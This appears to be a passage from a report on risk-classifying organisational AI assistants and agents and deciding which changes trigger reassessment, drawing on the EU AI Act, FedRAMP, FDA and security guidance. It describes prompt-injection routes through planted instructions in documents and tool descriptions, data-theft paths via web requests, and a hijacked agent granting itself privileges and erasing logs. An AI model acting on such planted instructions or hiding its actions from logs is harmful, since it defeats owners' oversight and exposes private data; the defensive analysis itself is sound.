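Owners have a reason to make a deployment sound less capable than it is. The mail assistant's assessment takes an estimated 220 hours and the help assistant's takes 20, so an owner in a hurry might call the mail assistant "a tool that helps staff answer questions" and not mention that it sends mail. There seems to be no published count of how often this happens, but the opportunity is common. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that, under the Act, providers and deployers assess the risk when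 they classify their own systems. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) reports that a scenario near the line between limited and minimal risk can often be placed in either class, depending on the choice of keywords.

Owners can also choose the wrong class by honest mistake. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied 78 employees of a large company who used a web tool to classify AI systems under the Act. Of the 67 who worked without an observer, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. The questions about banned practices concerned the system's intended use, but several people in the observed group answered them by imagining how someone might misuse it, which often led to the wrong class.

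Assessors have the opposite incentive. Their managers may blame them for an incident in a deployment they classed too low, but are unlikely to notice hours wasted on one they classed too high. People may choose too high a class even without that pressure. In the CSET experiment, 64% of respondents saw a fundamental risk to human rights in a tool that only scored the quality of face images. Aiken suggests that news coverage of facial recognition may have influenced them.

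If cautious assessors rounded up 20 more of the 200 deployments in the earlier example to the long assessment, they would add 4,000 hours to the original 10,000. Testers might then reach the truly dangerous deployments later.

### Large differences within a class

Assessors can agree on a class that still groups very different deployments together. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that send email, manage files and run commands. They reach only level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, because level 3 requires an agent to recognise when a task is beyond its competence and hand it to a person. An assessor who read "level 2 of 5" as "fairly safe" would badly underestimate what these agents can do.

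Giving a product a single class also hides differences in how much autonomy its users allow. Li and colleagues put OpenClaw at level 2 by design, since a person approves each action, but at level 4 as many people use it, with approval permanently granted. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that the autonomy developers give coding agents varies much more between developers than between activities. Even for testing code, 12% of developers supervised the agent closely, while 13% let it work independently on planning.

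Adding classes would separate these cases but would probably reduce agreement. Wang and colleagues achieved their high κ with two levels. They concede that their high-autonomy group combines agents whose plan a person approves in advance with agents that only report afterwards. An organisation can avoid some of this trade-off by using a few broad classes to set assessment depth and also recording each deployment's full capability profile.

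### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is a rubric with worked examples. In Schnitzer and colleagues' study, people opened the definitions and examples more than any other help. They also valued having an expert to ask, but only 9% of the larger group looked up the contact details, so one expert could probably serve many owners. However, someone has to write the examples and replace them as products change.

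Asking about facts instead of levels should also help. "Can it send email outside the company?" leaves less room for opinion than "How autonomous is it?" But the assessor needs enough information to answer. In the CSET experiment, respondents did no better than chance at identifying the structure of three systems' data, probably in part because the descriptions were too short. Assessors can avoid relying on the owner's wording by reading the deployment's settings, but they need access to those settings and the skill to interpret them.

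A second assessor could classify a random tenth of the deployments without seeing the first assessor's results. For 200 deployments, at three hours per desk review, this would take 60 hours, plus time to settle disagreements. A language model could do the second rating more cheaply, but someone would still have to settle the disagreements. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra separately rated 50 agent systems. They differed on 131 of 450 ratings, and the author still had to check every final label.

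Assessors can also withhold a grade when they lack evidence. Naik and colleagues left 12 of their 30 agents ungraded because the models did not have the necessary files. An organisation could assign an unclear deployment to the highest of its possible classes until the owner provides evidence, which would give owners less reason to write vague descriptions. However, this would delay some harmless deployments, and if the delays are long, their owners may stop declaring new ones.

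## Which changes should trigger a reclassification?

The company's help assistant was in class 2 at launch, when it could retrieve only personnel policies. If its owner connects it to the company's leave records, class 2 may no longer be correct. Stanford University expects its members to update a system's classification as its capabilities change, but an organisation also needs to know which changes should trigger an update and how much work each one requires.

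### Two questions after a change

After a change, the organisation should ask whether the class is still right (reclassification) and whether any tests need repeating (reassessment). A change can require one without the other. If the vendor replaces the model inside the help assistant, the class normally stays the same, but the old test results may no longer hold. If the owner removes a tool, the class may fall even though there is little new to test.

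This rule covers both questions:

1. After any change to what the deployment can read, remember, reach or do, or to the people and software around it, work out the capability profile again.
2. If the profile differs from the one at the last assessment, test the paths that the change opened or altered.
3. If the new class requires a deeper assessment, carry out the full assessment for that class.

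Like the scoring rule behind the classes, this procedure is an untested illustration. Its first step needs to be quick because people will apply it to many changes that turn out not to matter. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) similarly separates changes that could affect what an agent should be allowed to do from the smaller number that are found to do so when the agent is re-evaluated. Shajari's prototype handled both kinds correctly in scripted tests, but only for one simulated trading agent.

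A full assessment doesn't have to repeat every test. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, explains that the EU's general guide to product rules lets a manufacturer keep test results for the parts of a product that a modification did not affect. Shajari's distinction between whether evidence is valid and whether it still applies helps in deciding which results to keep. A refusal test from March remains a true record of what the help assistant did then, but it may not apply in June if the assistant now searches different documents, since documents can change how often a model refuses.

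*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) gives the example of a fictional banking assistant that reads customers' bills and arranges payments. When the bank adds a new source of bills, it must check, among other things, where the bills come from, how the connection is configured, and whether a bill could carry hidden instructions. The bank can keep its evidence about payment approval if payments still run the same way. The assistant may not use the new source until the bank has closed the gaps.

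Cuneo and colleagues would let an organisation narrow an agent's permissions immediately, but require a new decision to widen them. The help assistant's owner could therefore disconnect a data source immediately, but should leave a new connector switched off until the tests are done.

### Twelve common triggers

The table applies the illustrative classes to twelve common changes. "Retest" means the class normally stays the same but the affected paths need testing.

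| Change | Normal result | What to test or check |
|---|---|---|
| New data source | Retest | False passages, document permissions, refusals |
| Source opened to outside writers | Class rises | Instructions planted from an outsider's account |
| New connector | Class rises | The account, the scope and the routes out |
| Memory switched on | Retest | A false instruction carried from one session to the next |
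| Read access becomes write access | Class rises | Wrong, repeated and irreversible actions |
| Approval removed | Retest | The actions that people used to stop |
| Code execution | Class rises to 4 | Everything the code can reach |
| New users | Neither | Whether they may read every source |
| Sub-agents | Class rises if they can do more | Requests and results passed between agents |
| Model swap | Retest | Refusals and resistance to hidden instructions |
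| Incident | Retest | The path that the attack or mistake took |
| Passing of time | Neither | Whether the profile still matches the settings |

Most of these results have exceptions. Adding a second folder of policies leaves the help assistant in class 2, but adding a payroll folder would move it to class 3 because the model could then reach sensitive information about other people. For a writing assistant with no retrieval, adding even a folder of harmless documents raises the class from 1 to 2. Adding memory also moves a writing assistant from class 1 to 2, but it doesn't change the help assistant's class, which is already 2.

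Letting outsiders edit a source that the deployment reads is a change that is easy to miss, because nobody modifies the deployment itself. Suppose the personnel department lets an outside pension provider edit the pension pages in the policy folder. The assistant's model, account and tools stay the same, but it now reads text that an outsider can write, so it belongs in class 3.

A new connector usually raises a deployment's class because the services people connect, such as mail or customer records, tend to hold private information or text written by strangers. A connector that only reads the company's opening hours would not raise it. A deployment can also gain write access without a new tool, when someone widens the permissions of an existing connector.

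Removing human approval doesn't change the illustrative class, because an untested approval button doesn't lower the class under that rule. If an assessor had lowered the class after testing the approval step, removing the step should raise it again. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the European Commission's draft guidelines similarly require human involvement for high-risk systems but don't consider it when determining whether a system is high-risk.

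Giving fifty more employees access to the help assistant does not change its class. Giving contractors access might, if some policies are not meant for them, and opening it to the public would raise it to class 3. Adding a sub-agent that searches the same policies only requires testing the handover to it, but adding one that can run code moves the whole system to class 4.

A model swap matters most for deployments that can run code. Those are already in class 4, so a swap usually leads to a retest rather than a reclassification. The customer may not have chosen the swap. In one of CERRE's examples, a vendor replaces the model in a hiring tool with a newer version, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly.

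An incident changes the class only if it shows that the profile was wrong. For example, if the help assistant quotes a salary, it had access to more than policies all along. Cuneo and colleagues point out that a long period without incidents is evidence only if the organisation would have detected a failure.

Time alone changes nothing in the profile, but people forget to report changes, and attackers improve.

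### Changes that leave the deployment alone

Most of the twelve triggers are changes an owner makes to a deployment. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses a broader grouping that includes changes to safeguards, such as a sandbox or logging, and changes in the phase of a task. In the paper's example, a coding agent moves from editing and testing a program to publishing it. No component has changed, but the next action has much larger consequences.

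A capability profile handles part of that problem because it counts the agent's ability to publish from the first day, whether or not the agent has used it. A change in how people use the output is harder to catch. If managers began to treat the help assistant's answers as decisions on who gets parental leave, a mistake would harm employees far more, and that would be a reason to raise the class even though no setting had changed.

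A deployment's surroundings can change too. Shajari describes a trading agent whose developers tested it under normal market conditions. A severe market disruption makes those tests inapplicable, so the firm might cut the agent's trading limits or require approval for each trade until conditions return to normal.

A deployment's surroundings also include other deployments. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system, as planned, and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores unlike those it was tested on and may perform worse, although nobody has updated it. An owner who changes a deployment should therefore tell the owners of any deployments that use its output.

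### The same change in two deployments

Suppose the company adds web search to both an isolated chatbot with no connectors and the mail assistant, which reads the personnel department's mailbox and sends replies.

A rough count shows why the results differ:

theft paths = W × P × O

W is the number of sources that outsiders can write to, P is the number of stores of private information, and O is the number of routes by which text can leave. Web search adds one to W because outsiders write web pages, and one to O because a search request can carry text to an outside site.

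The chatbot has no private store, so P is 0 and there are still no theft paths. A hostile page could distort an answer or capture what the user had just typed, but it could steal nothing else. The mail assistant started with one of each, so it had one path. With web search, it has 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 paths. Two of the new paths send text out through a web request, so a safeguard that checks only outgoing emails would miss them.

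The change in class suggests the opposite. Under the illustrative rule, the chatbot jumps from class 1 to class 3 because it now reads from a live service whose content outsiders write. The mail assistant stays in class 4 because that is the highest class. A team that ranked changes by how many classes they moved a deployment would test the chatbot first.

The second step of the decision rule corrects for this by requiring tests of the mail assistant's new paths even though its class has not changed. For the chatbot, an assessor could reasonably choose class 2 and note that it has no private data to lose. The count is crude because it ignores how much data each store holds and includes some paths that software can block.

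### Five changes to the help assistant

The help assistant might change five times in its first two years. The hours in the table are guesses, and each class reflects all the changes so far.

| Change | New in the profile | Class | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 140 policies with four editors | 2 | Full class 2 assessment | 20 |
| 1. The IT department adds 60 how-to guides | A second internal source with six editors | 2 | A false passage and a few refusal tests | 3 |
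| 2. The owner turns on memory, kept separately for each employee | Notes that last between sessions | 2 | Tests across two sessions | 6 |
| 3. The owner connects the leave records, read-only, with each employee's own rights | Managers' sessions can reach their teams' sick leave | 3 | Full class 3 assessment | 120 |
| 4. The assistant can submit and cancel leave requests | Changes records | 4 | Full class 4 assessment, keeping results that still apply | 150 |
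| 5. The owner replaces that tool with a link to the leave form | No longer changes records | 3 | A check that the tool and its permission are gone | 2 |

The third change raises the class because a manager's session can open the whole team's leave records, while a trainee's can open only the trainee's own. The class has to reflect the most that any user's session can reach.

It also makes the second change riskier. The memory passed its tests when the assistant had little of importance to store. Now a manager's assistant might save a note that someone is off sick, and keep it after the manager has moved to another team and lost the right to see that person's records. The tests for the leave connector must therefore cover the memory too.

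The fourth change takes 150 hours to assess, and its main benefit is that employees don't have to fill in a short form. If the owner had seen that estimate before building the tool, they might have chosen the link instead. Proposing the third and fourth changes together would also have saved about 50 hours, because a single class 4 assessment takes about 220 hours and assessing the two changes separately takes 270.

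The fifth change lowers the class only once both the tool and the permission have been removed, because someone with a stolen token could otherwise still change leave records. Even if the leave records were disconnected altogether, the assistant would return to class 2 only after someone had cleared its memory of anything saved from them.

### How existing rules set the threshold

Published rules use several tests for whether a change is big enough to matter. The help assistant's read-only leave connector, the third change in the table, is a useful case for comparing them.

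NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018) contains the US government's general test. It defines a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system", as quoted in *Significant Changes* from FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies. The leave connector probably qualifies, because it gives the model access to sick-leave records. But whoever applies the definition has to make that judgement, and an owner in a hurry could argue that it doesn't qualify because employees could already see those records in the leave system.

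The EU's AI Act has a narrower test. A conformity assessment checks a high-risk system against the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a change to a system already in use is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), the system then needs a new conformity assessment. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the modified system is legally a new one.

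The leave connector would probably not meet this test, no matter how many records it exposes. Explaining policies and showing leave balances are unlikely to count as high-risk uses, so there would be no conformity assessment to compare the change with. CERRE identifies the same gap for general-purpose assistants and agents.

Whether a change to a high-risk system triggers reclassification can depend on what the provider wrote down in advance. CERRE describes a retailer that buys a tool to rank job applicants, then feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, uses it to choose staff for promotion, and adds analysis of video recordings. Together, these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if nobody anticipated them. A provider that had planned for some of the extra data might not need a new assessment for that part. Providers therefore have a reason to describe the original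 system broadly.

A company can also take on high-risk duties by changing a system's purpose. Under Article 25, a company that turned the help assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants would become the provider of a high-risk system. Mondaq reports that the Commission's draft guidelines call for assessing linked systems as a whole when they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, so splitting the ranking between two agents would not avoid those duties.

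These duties have been postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and education. For AI in products such as machinery, they have been postponed to 2 August 2028. According to CERRE, the Commission was still preparing guidance in June 2026 on substantial modification under the AI Act.

The European Commission has finished non-binding guidance on the same term in another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products. *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* (July 2026) mentions 67 practical examples. According to CERRE, the test in the earlier draft was whether an update brings new ways to attack, allows new attack scenarios, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The leave connector would very likely meet that test. The law applies to products on the market, so a company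 could use the test for its own assistant without being bound by it.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard also called EN 304 223, uses several thresholds. ETSI recommends that developers treat a "major" update as a new version and test its security again, but does not define "major", so it is unclear whether the leave connector counts. Other provisions, which are mandatory for anyone following the standard, fit the connector better. A new setting or configuration option requires threat modelling, and any permission on another system requires a risk assessment. A company following the standard would therefore have to assess the risks of the leave connector, but could argue about whether to test it.

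techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* notes that the standard builds on the UK government's code of practice for AI cyber security. That code is voluntary, so a UK company following it would be choosing its threshold, much as it would with the illustrative rule.

Cuneo and colleagues give the broadest list of triggers. They call for a targeted reassessment when behaviour, cost, obligations, data, models, tools, dependencies, scale or authority changes. The leave connector meets at least three of these conditions, so it would be hard to overlook. But a rise in the vendor's prices would also trigger a reassessment. That makes sense for a framework that also asks whether a deployment is worth its cost, but a security team would want to leave cost out. The framework has not been empirically validated.

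ETSI's mandatory provisions and Cuneo and colleagues' list are more useful than the AI Act's definition for deciding when to test, because they apply to the connector itself. The AI Act's definition determines when a legal duty arises, and a company could comply while adding a dangerous connector to an assistant that is not high-risk under the Act.

### Too many triggers or too few

The main objection to a broad list of triggers is that it would give reviewers too much work. If each of an organisation's 200 deployments changed once a month, reviewers would face 2,400 changes a year. A 20-hour assessment after each change would take 48,000 hours, more than the 44,000 hours needed to give every deployment the longest assessment once.

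The decision rule reduces the work that a broad list of triggers creates, because most changes should stop at the first step. Suppose a system has 2,400 changes a year and each takes five minutes to record in the profile. If one in ten also needs 5 hours of path tests, and one in a hundred raises the required depth and needs a 120-hour assessment, the yearly total would be 200 + 1,200 + 2,880 = 4,280 hours. These rates are invented, and the total is sensitive to the last one. If one change in twenty needed the 120-hour assessment, the total would be 15,800 hours. Zhang and Zhang propose measuring how often harmless changes cause unnecessary interruptions, but they have not yet done so.

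Narrow triggers can miss relevant changes. Zhang and Zhang compare two simple policies. Ending permission whenever anything in an agent's configuration changes catches every recorded change but interrupts many harmless ones. Ending it only when the list of tools changes misses changes to instructions, memory, safeguards and the phase of the task. A profile that also records writers, users, memory and approval falls between the two.

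People also adapt to the threshold. OWASP's *NIST SP 800 37r1 FPD Appendix F* (2009) records reviewers' comments on a NIST draft. NIST had until then left "significant change" undefined, and according to one comment, many agencies decided that no change was ever significant, largely to avoid authorising their systems again. But according to another, the proposed definition could cover almost any activity on a computer, and there was a worry that agencies would put off valuable upgrades. These are opinions, but the incentives are plausible. An owner is more likely to report a change if reporting it usually takes only five minutes.

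CERRE makes a similar argument about the AI Act, warning that too broad a reading would discourage companies from improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to its series of papers, and large technology companies would benefit from a narrow reading. But CERRE concedes that many small updates could add up to a substantial modification, and suggests checking for this periodically.

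Assessing a range of changes in advance can reduce the number of triggers. Zhang and Zhang propose setting a fixed limit on what an agent may ever do under a given permission, and letting its active permissions vary within that limit. The help assistant's profile could similarly allow any folder that contains no personal data and that only employees can edit. The 60 IT guides would then have needed only a check of those two conditions.

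This approach also suits agents that change themselves. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a coding agent that installs a software package can then do anything the package can do. Reviewing every installation would make the agent useless. If the profile says from the start that the agent may install any package, the assessor can examine that permission once, but the organisation has to assess everything the permission allows, even if the agent rarely uses most of it.

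Small changes that add up are easier to catch if the organisation compares each new profile with the last one it assessed. Suppose the company retests the help assistant when the number of people who can edit its sources rises by more than ten, and that number starts at four and grows by nine a month. If the company compares each month with the one before, the rise is always nine, so after a year 112 people can edit the sources and the company still hasn't retested the assistant. If it compares each month with the last assessment, it finds a rise of 18 in the second month and retests. To make this comparison, the company needs a saved copy of the assessed profile. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends keeping dated versions of an agent's tools, memory and policies for much the same reason.

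Some accumulated changes never appear in a deployment's profile. In another of CERRE's examples, a company gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. Personnel staff use it to summarise CVs, and some start using it to compare candidates. No setting changes, and CERRE considers it unclear whether the company has become the provider of a high-risk system. A yearly conversation of about an hour with the people who use each deployment could reveal this kind of change. A company with 200 deployments would need around 200 hours a year, and could start with the deployments that handle information about people.

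## How are capability changes noticed, and what should happen next?

A trigger works only if somebody notices the change. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies gave the example of an organisation that uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at first deployment. Over time, other agents rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool the agent uses and gains all of the agent's access, which is enough to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because every action came from a trusted agent.

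The example is hypothetical but plausible, because nobody in it makes an obviously dangerous change. The permissions were too broad at the start, and they became more dangerous as other agents began to depend on this one. A second review could have caught both problems.

The same thing can happen within hours. Some software checks an agent's permissions only at startup and then reuses the result. In another of the agencies' examples, a customer support agent works this way, so an attacker who controls its scheduling component can use account-management functions that should require a fresh check each time. An organisation that withdraws a permission should therefore check whether the running agent still has it.

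### Five changes an owner can miss

Owners usually know about the changes they make themselves. The changes below can happen without them.

| Change | Why the owner may not know | How to detect it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier switches on a feature | It arrives in an update and is on by default | Notice required by contract, and a comparison of current settings with a saved copy | Features that have no visible setting |
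| A user adds a connector | Only that user sees the consent screen | A regular look at the list of authorised applications | Connections made through personal accounts |
| A tool server alters its tools after approval | The connector keeps its name and its token | A comparison of the live tool list with the approved one | New code behind an unchanged description |
| Permissions accumulate | Each grant is small and has a good reason | Logs of permission changes, compared with the assessed profile | New files in a folder the agent could already open |
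| The vendor updates the model | The model keeps the same name | A pinned version, or the same tests run repeatedly | Behaviour that the tests do not cover |

All of these checks require a record of what the deployment should contain. For ordinary software, that record is a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components and their versions. The Australian Signals Directorate refers buyers of agents to US guidance on these lists and to a G7 document on extending them to AI. For an AI deployment, the record would be the capability profile plus the exact versions of the system prompt, tools and connectors.

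An inventory will soon be wrong if nobody updates it. The agencies recommend keeping a registry of approved agents, comparing it periodically with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent not on it. Denying access also helps reveal unregistered agents, because their owners will probably complain when the agents stop working.

Changes to tools are harder to spot. A deployment that uses the Model Context Protocol gets a list of tools from a server, with each tool's name, description and input format. The descriptions go into the model's input. Whoever runs the server can therefore add a tool, or put an instruction in an existing tool's description, without the customer's approval.

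To catch this, the customer's software can compute a fingerprint of each tool's description and input format on the day of approval. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if any character of the text changes. The software recomputes it at every connection and blocks any tool that doesn't match. But the fingerprint doesn't cover the code on the supplier's server, so a tool that looks up orders could start sending copies elsewhere while its description stayed the same. An organisation that runs the tool server itself can lock the code to one version. If it relies on a supplier's server, its main option is to limit how much data the tool receives.

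Vendors often offer a model under a general name that always points to the latest version and under dated names that each point to a fixed version. Pinning means requesting a dated version, so that the deployer can plan updates instead of receiving them unannounced. This works only until the vendor retires that version, and buyers of finished products may not be able to pin.

An organisation that has not pinned a model's version can look for changes in the model's behaviour. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the medical software consultancy Innolitics, describes a test that the firm proposed in 2024. The manufacturer would rerun it every night to check whether a cloud vendor had changed a model without warning.

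Such a test detects large changes faster than small ones. Suppose the company sends its help assistant the same 200 harmful requests every night, and it normally answers 2% of them, or four. If a new model version answers 6%, an alarm set to go off at ten or more answers would do so on the first night about 77% of the time, and within two nights about 95% of the time. At the normal rate, the same alarm would go off falsely roughly three times a year. A rise from 2% to 3% would set it off on only about 8% of nights and could easily go unnoticed for a week or two. These rough figures treat the replies as independent, which is only approximately true when the requests never change.

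The agencies recommend logging every change to an agent's identity and privileges, and auditing the logs regularly. They also recommend preventing agents from writing to the logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. Otherwise a hijacked agent could give itself a privilege and erase the record of it.

A contract can require a supplier to announce new features, tools and model versions some weeks ahead and to leave new features off until the customer turns them on. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate pinned versions and change notices with their model vendors. A small company may have too little bargaining power to get either.

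An organisation can also let classifications expire, so that somebody has to review a deployment even if no check has found anything. If changes happen at random times, a yearly review finds them after six months on average, while a weekly automatic comparison finds them after three or four days. But a review can catch changes that automatic comparisons don't cover, such as managers starting to treat the help assistant's answers as decisions.

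Classifications might reasonably expire after six months for class 4, a year for class 3 and two years for the rest. Expiry needs a consequence, or owners will ignore it. A deployment with an expired classification could be barred from taking actions but still allowed to answer questions. If nobody complains, the deployment may no longer have an owner or users.

### How much organisations can see

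Only 21% of executives said they had complete visibility of their agents' permissions, tool use or data access, according to an AIUC-1 Consortium briefing reported by Help Net Security. In the same briefing, 86% of organisations had no visibility of their AI data flows, and the average enterprise had an estimated 1,200 unofficial AI applications.

These figures deserve caution because the article gives neither the sample size nor the survey behind the 21%, and the consortium promotes its own security standard for AI agents. "Complete" is also a strict standard, since an executive who could see 95% of what the agents do should still answer no. The other 79% may therefore see some of what their agents do, but the figure suggests that most organisations could not compare every live tool list with an approved one today.

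*AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports that 24% of European businesses in a Strand Partners survey commissioned by AWS had a documented approach to responsible AI use, and 10% had a data governance strategy. Markovic doesn't give the sample size. The low figures are a bad sign because documentation is easier to have than visibility into AI use.

### What to do when a change comes to light

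Suppose the company's mail assistant reaches its mailbox through a supplier's tool server. When the assistant was approved, the server offered tools to search, read and reply. On Monday, the comparison shows a fourth tool, which creates forwarding rules. An attacker who hijacked the assistant could use this tool to forward all the department's future email to an outside address.

The alert should go to the assistant's owner, who knows whether anybody asked for the tool, and to the security team, who can check the logs for any use of it. The owners of any other deployments that use the same server also need to know. It is much easier to decide who owns an agent's risk before an alert than during one, and the Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to settle this in their policies.

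Blocking the new tool for now does no harm, since the assistant worked without it last week. Some changes can't wait. If the vendor replaced the model overnight, the company is already using the new one. If a supplier releases a fix for a serious flaw, delaying it for a month of testing could be more dangerous than installing it at once and testing afterwards.

When a change is already live, the company can limit the damage it could do. After an unannounced model update, the mail assistant could go back to drafting replies for an employee to send. Other temporary limits include a smaller group of users, a cap on payments and a ban on outside addresses. The agencies recommend rules that automatically cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, which is useful outside working hours. Each limit needs an end date and a named person who can lift it. Without those, employees will work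 around the limit or quietly remove it.

Much of the retesting can be automatic. Nancy Wang of 1Password told Help Net Security that model updates, prompt changes and new configurations should each trigger a prepared set of attacks, and that experts should then review only meaningful differences from the last run. Sanmi Koyejo's laboratory at Stanford reports that choosing the attacks automatically cut computing costs by 42% to 58% compared with simpler methods and covered more weaknesses. But a saved set of attacks becomes outdated, and attacks written for a particular model can work far better, as they did in CAISI's tests. After a model update, a class 4 deployment should therefore also be tested with new attacks for a day or two. If the company only blocks the forwarding tool, it only needs to test whether the block works.

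Some risk will remain after the tests, and somebody has to accept it. That person should be able to say no and should be accountable for any loss. For the help assistant, this could be its owner, the head of personnel. For the mail assistant, it should probably be a more senior manager with written advice from the security team, because an owner who wants a feature is badly placed to judge its risks alone. The record should include the remaining risk and when the acceptance expires.

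Finally, an organisation needs a way to return an agent to behaviour it knows is good, and the agencies recommend keeping earlier versions for this purpose. For the mail assistant, this requires saved copies of the system prompt, settings, tool list, permissions and memory, plus a model version that the vendor still offers. Restoring these does not unsend emails or remove a forwarding rule, which will keep running in the mail system after the assistant has lost the tool that created it. The organisation also has to delete any notes the assistant saved during the bad period, and an older version may bring back an old flaw. A rollback is worth practising once before launch, when a missing copy of the prompt is easiest to fix.

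### Approval before every change

The simplest control is to hold every significant change until someone approves it. FedRAMP, the US programme for cloud services, long worked this way. Providers had to request and receive the government's permission before making a significant change, though routine recurring changes were exempt even then.

Approval in advance gives the best protection, because untested changes never reach live data. It also gives reviewers a real chance to refuse a change, which they lose once people depend on the new feature. However, it delays improvements. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) calls the requirement one of the largest historical incentives for providers to build separate government versions of their services. Providers did not want one government customer to hold up improvements for everybody else.

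A company that reviews its own AI deployments has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a review takes a month and a deployment changes monthly, a change is always waiting for review. Owners will then tend to submit changes in batches, which makes each review harder.

### FedRAMP's notifications

FedRAMP's replacement lets providers go ahead with most changes as long as they tell their customers. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) attaches different duties to different types of change:

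| Type | Example | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches, refreshed access tokens | No formal notice |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal customer data to new services | Notice within 10 business days after finishing, including any new risks |
| Transformative | A new AI capability that affects federal customer data in a different way, for example by training on it | Initial plans at least 30 business days before starting and final plans at least 10 before, then notices within 5 business days of finishing and of completing the checks |
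| Change of certification class | Moving the whole service to another class | A new assessment, outside the notification process |

The provider decides which type applies and must keep records of how it decided. Each notice must explain the choice, describe the effect on customers, include an impact analysis and give the approver's name and title. Notices must also be available in a machine-readable format, so a customer could sort them automatically. The provider should bring in an outside assessor before a transformative change if security decisions need human judgement.

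In an emergency, a provider may make even a transformative change before sending the notices and completing the assessment. FedRAMP may require a provider under a corrective action plan to wait longer or ask for approval again. Providers have been able to adopt the current rules since 4 July 2026, and the rules become compulsory for existing services on 1 January 2027, with a grace period.

The notifications have two weaknesses as a pattern for AI deployments. The first is that providers classify their own changes, and a provider in a hurry has a reason to call a transformative change adaptive, because it can then give notice afterwards instead of 30 days' warning. The second is that the audit records help only if someone reads them.

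The other weakness is that adding a model to an approved service counts as an adaptive change, so customers may hear about it two weeks after it happens. That is fine for a chatbot but much more worrying for an agent that runs code, because a new model may be far better at breaking into networks, as GPT-6 Astra was in AISI's tests. Agencies with such agents would want to pin the model themselves.

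### The FDA's change plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a range of changes before anyone makes them. The maker of a medical device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later carry out the planned changes without a new submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

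- a description of each planned change, which should be specific and one of only a few
- a protocol for making and testing the change, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all of them together.

The maker has to test a modified device against both the original version and the latest one, so that small losses in quality don't add up over successive updates. If a change fails its tests and the maker can't resolve the failure, it records the failure and does not release the change. The maker should also specify in the plan whether and how it would return devices to an earlier version. Changing the plan itself generally requires another submission. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that the exemption covers only changes made exactly as planned.

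One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that warns intensive care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The plan for updating the software allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies. In the first version of the example, the retrained model passes the tests, and the maker can release it. In the second, the retrained model can predict instability before it starts. The maker needs a new submission to advertise this ability, because the plan has no method for testing predictions.

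The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, have used such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on test patients who did not appear in the training data. Such plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports them for 28 of 168 devices from 2024 (16.7%). The FDA did not publish its final guidance until that December, so uncertainty about what it wanted may partly explain the low share.

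A company could write a similar plan for its help assistant. The plan might allow a newer model from the same vendor if that model answers no more of the 200 harmful requests than the old one, ignores instructions planted in a test policy, and keeps each employee's memory separate. The plan would not cover any new connector.

The idea doesn't transfer perfectly to security. Attackers adapt, unlike a lung disease, so a model that resists last year's attacks may still be easy to hijack. A security plan should require some new attacks each time. As in the intensive care example, a new model might pass every test in the plan and also be able to do something the plan didn't cover, such as break into the company's network. For deployments that run code, the plan should include a test of what the new model can reach from where it runs.

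The FDA has not settled how to treat models that device makers rent from other developers. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* notes that these devices can change through their prompts, retrieval and guardrails as well as their models. The FDA asks what should happen when the model's developer starts the change. It also asks what it should expect of a device maker that does not control the model, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper doesn't propose any policy, and comments closed on 19 October.

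### Which control suits which class

An organisation doesn't have to choose only one of these models. The table gives a possible division for the illustrative classes, based on the class that a deployment would have after the change:

| Class after the change | New data, connectors, memory or tools | Model updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner records the change | The owner records the change |
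| 2 | The owner tells the security team within 10 working days | Automatic tests |
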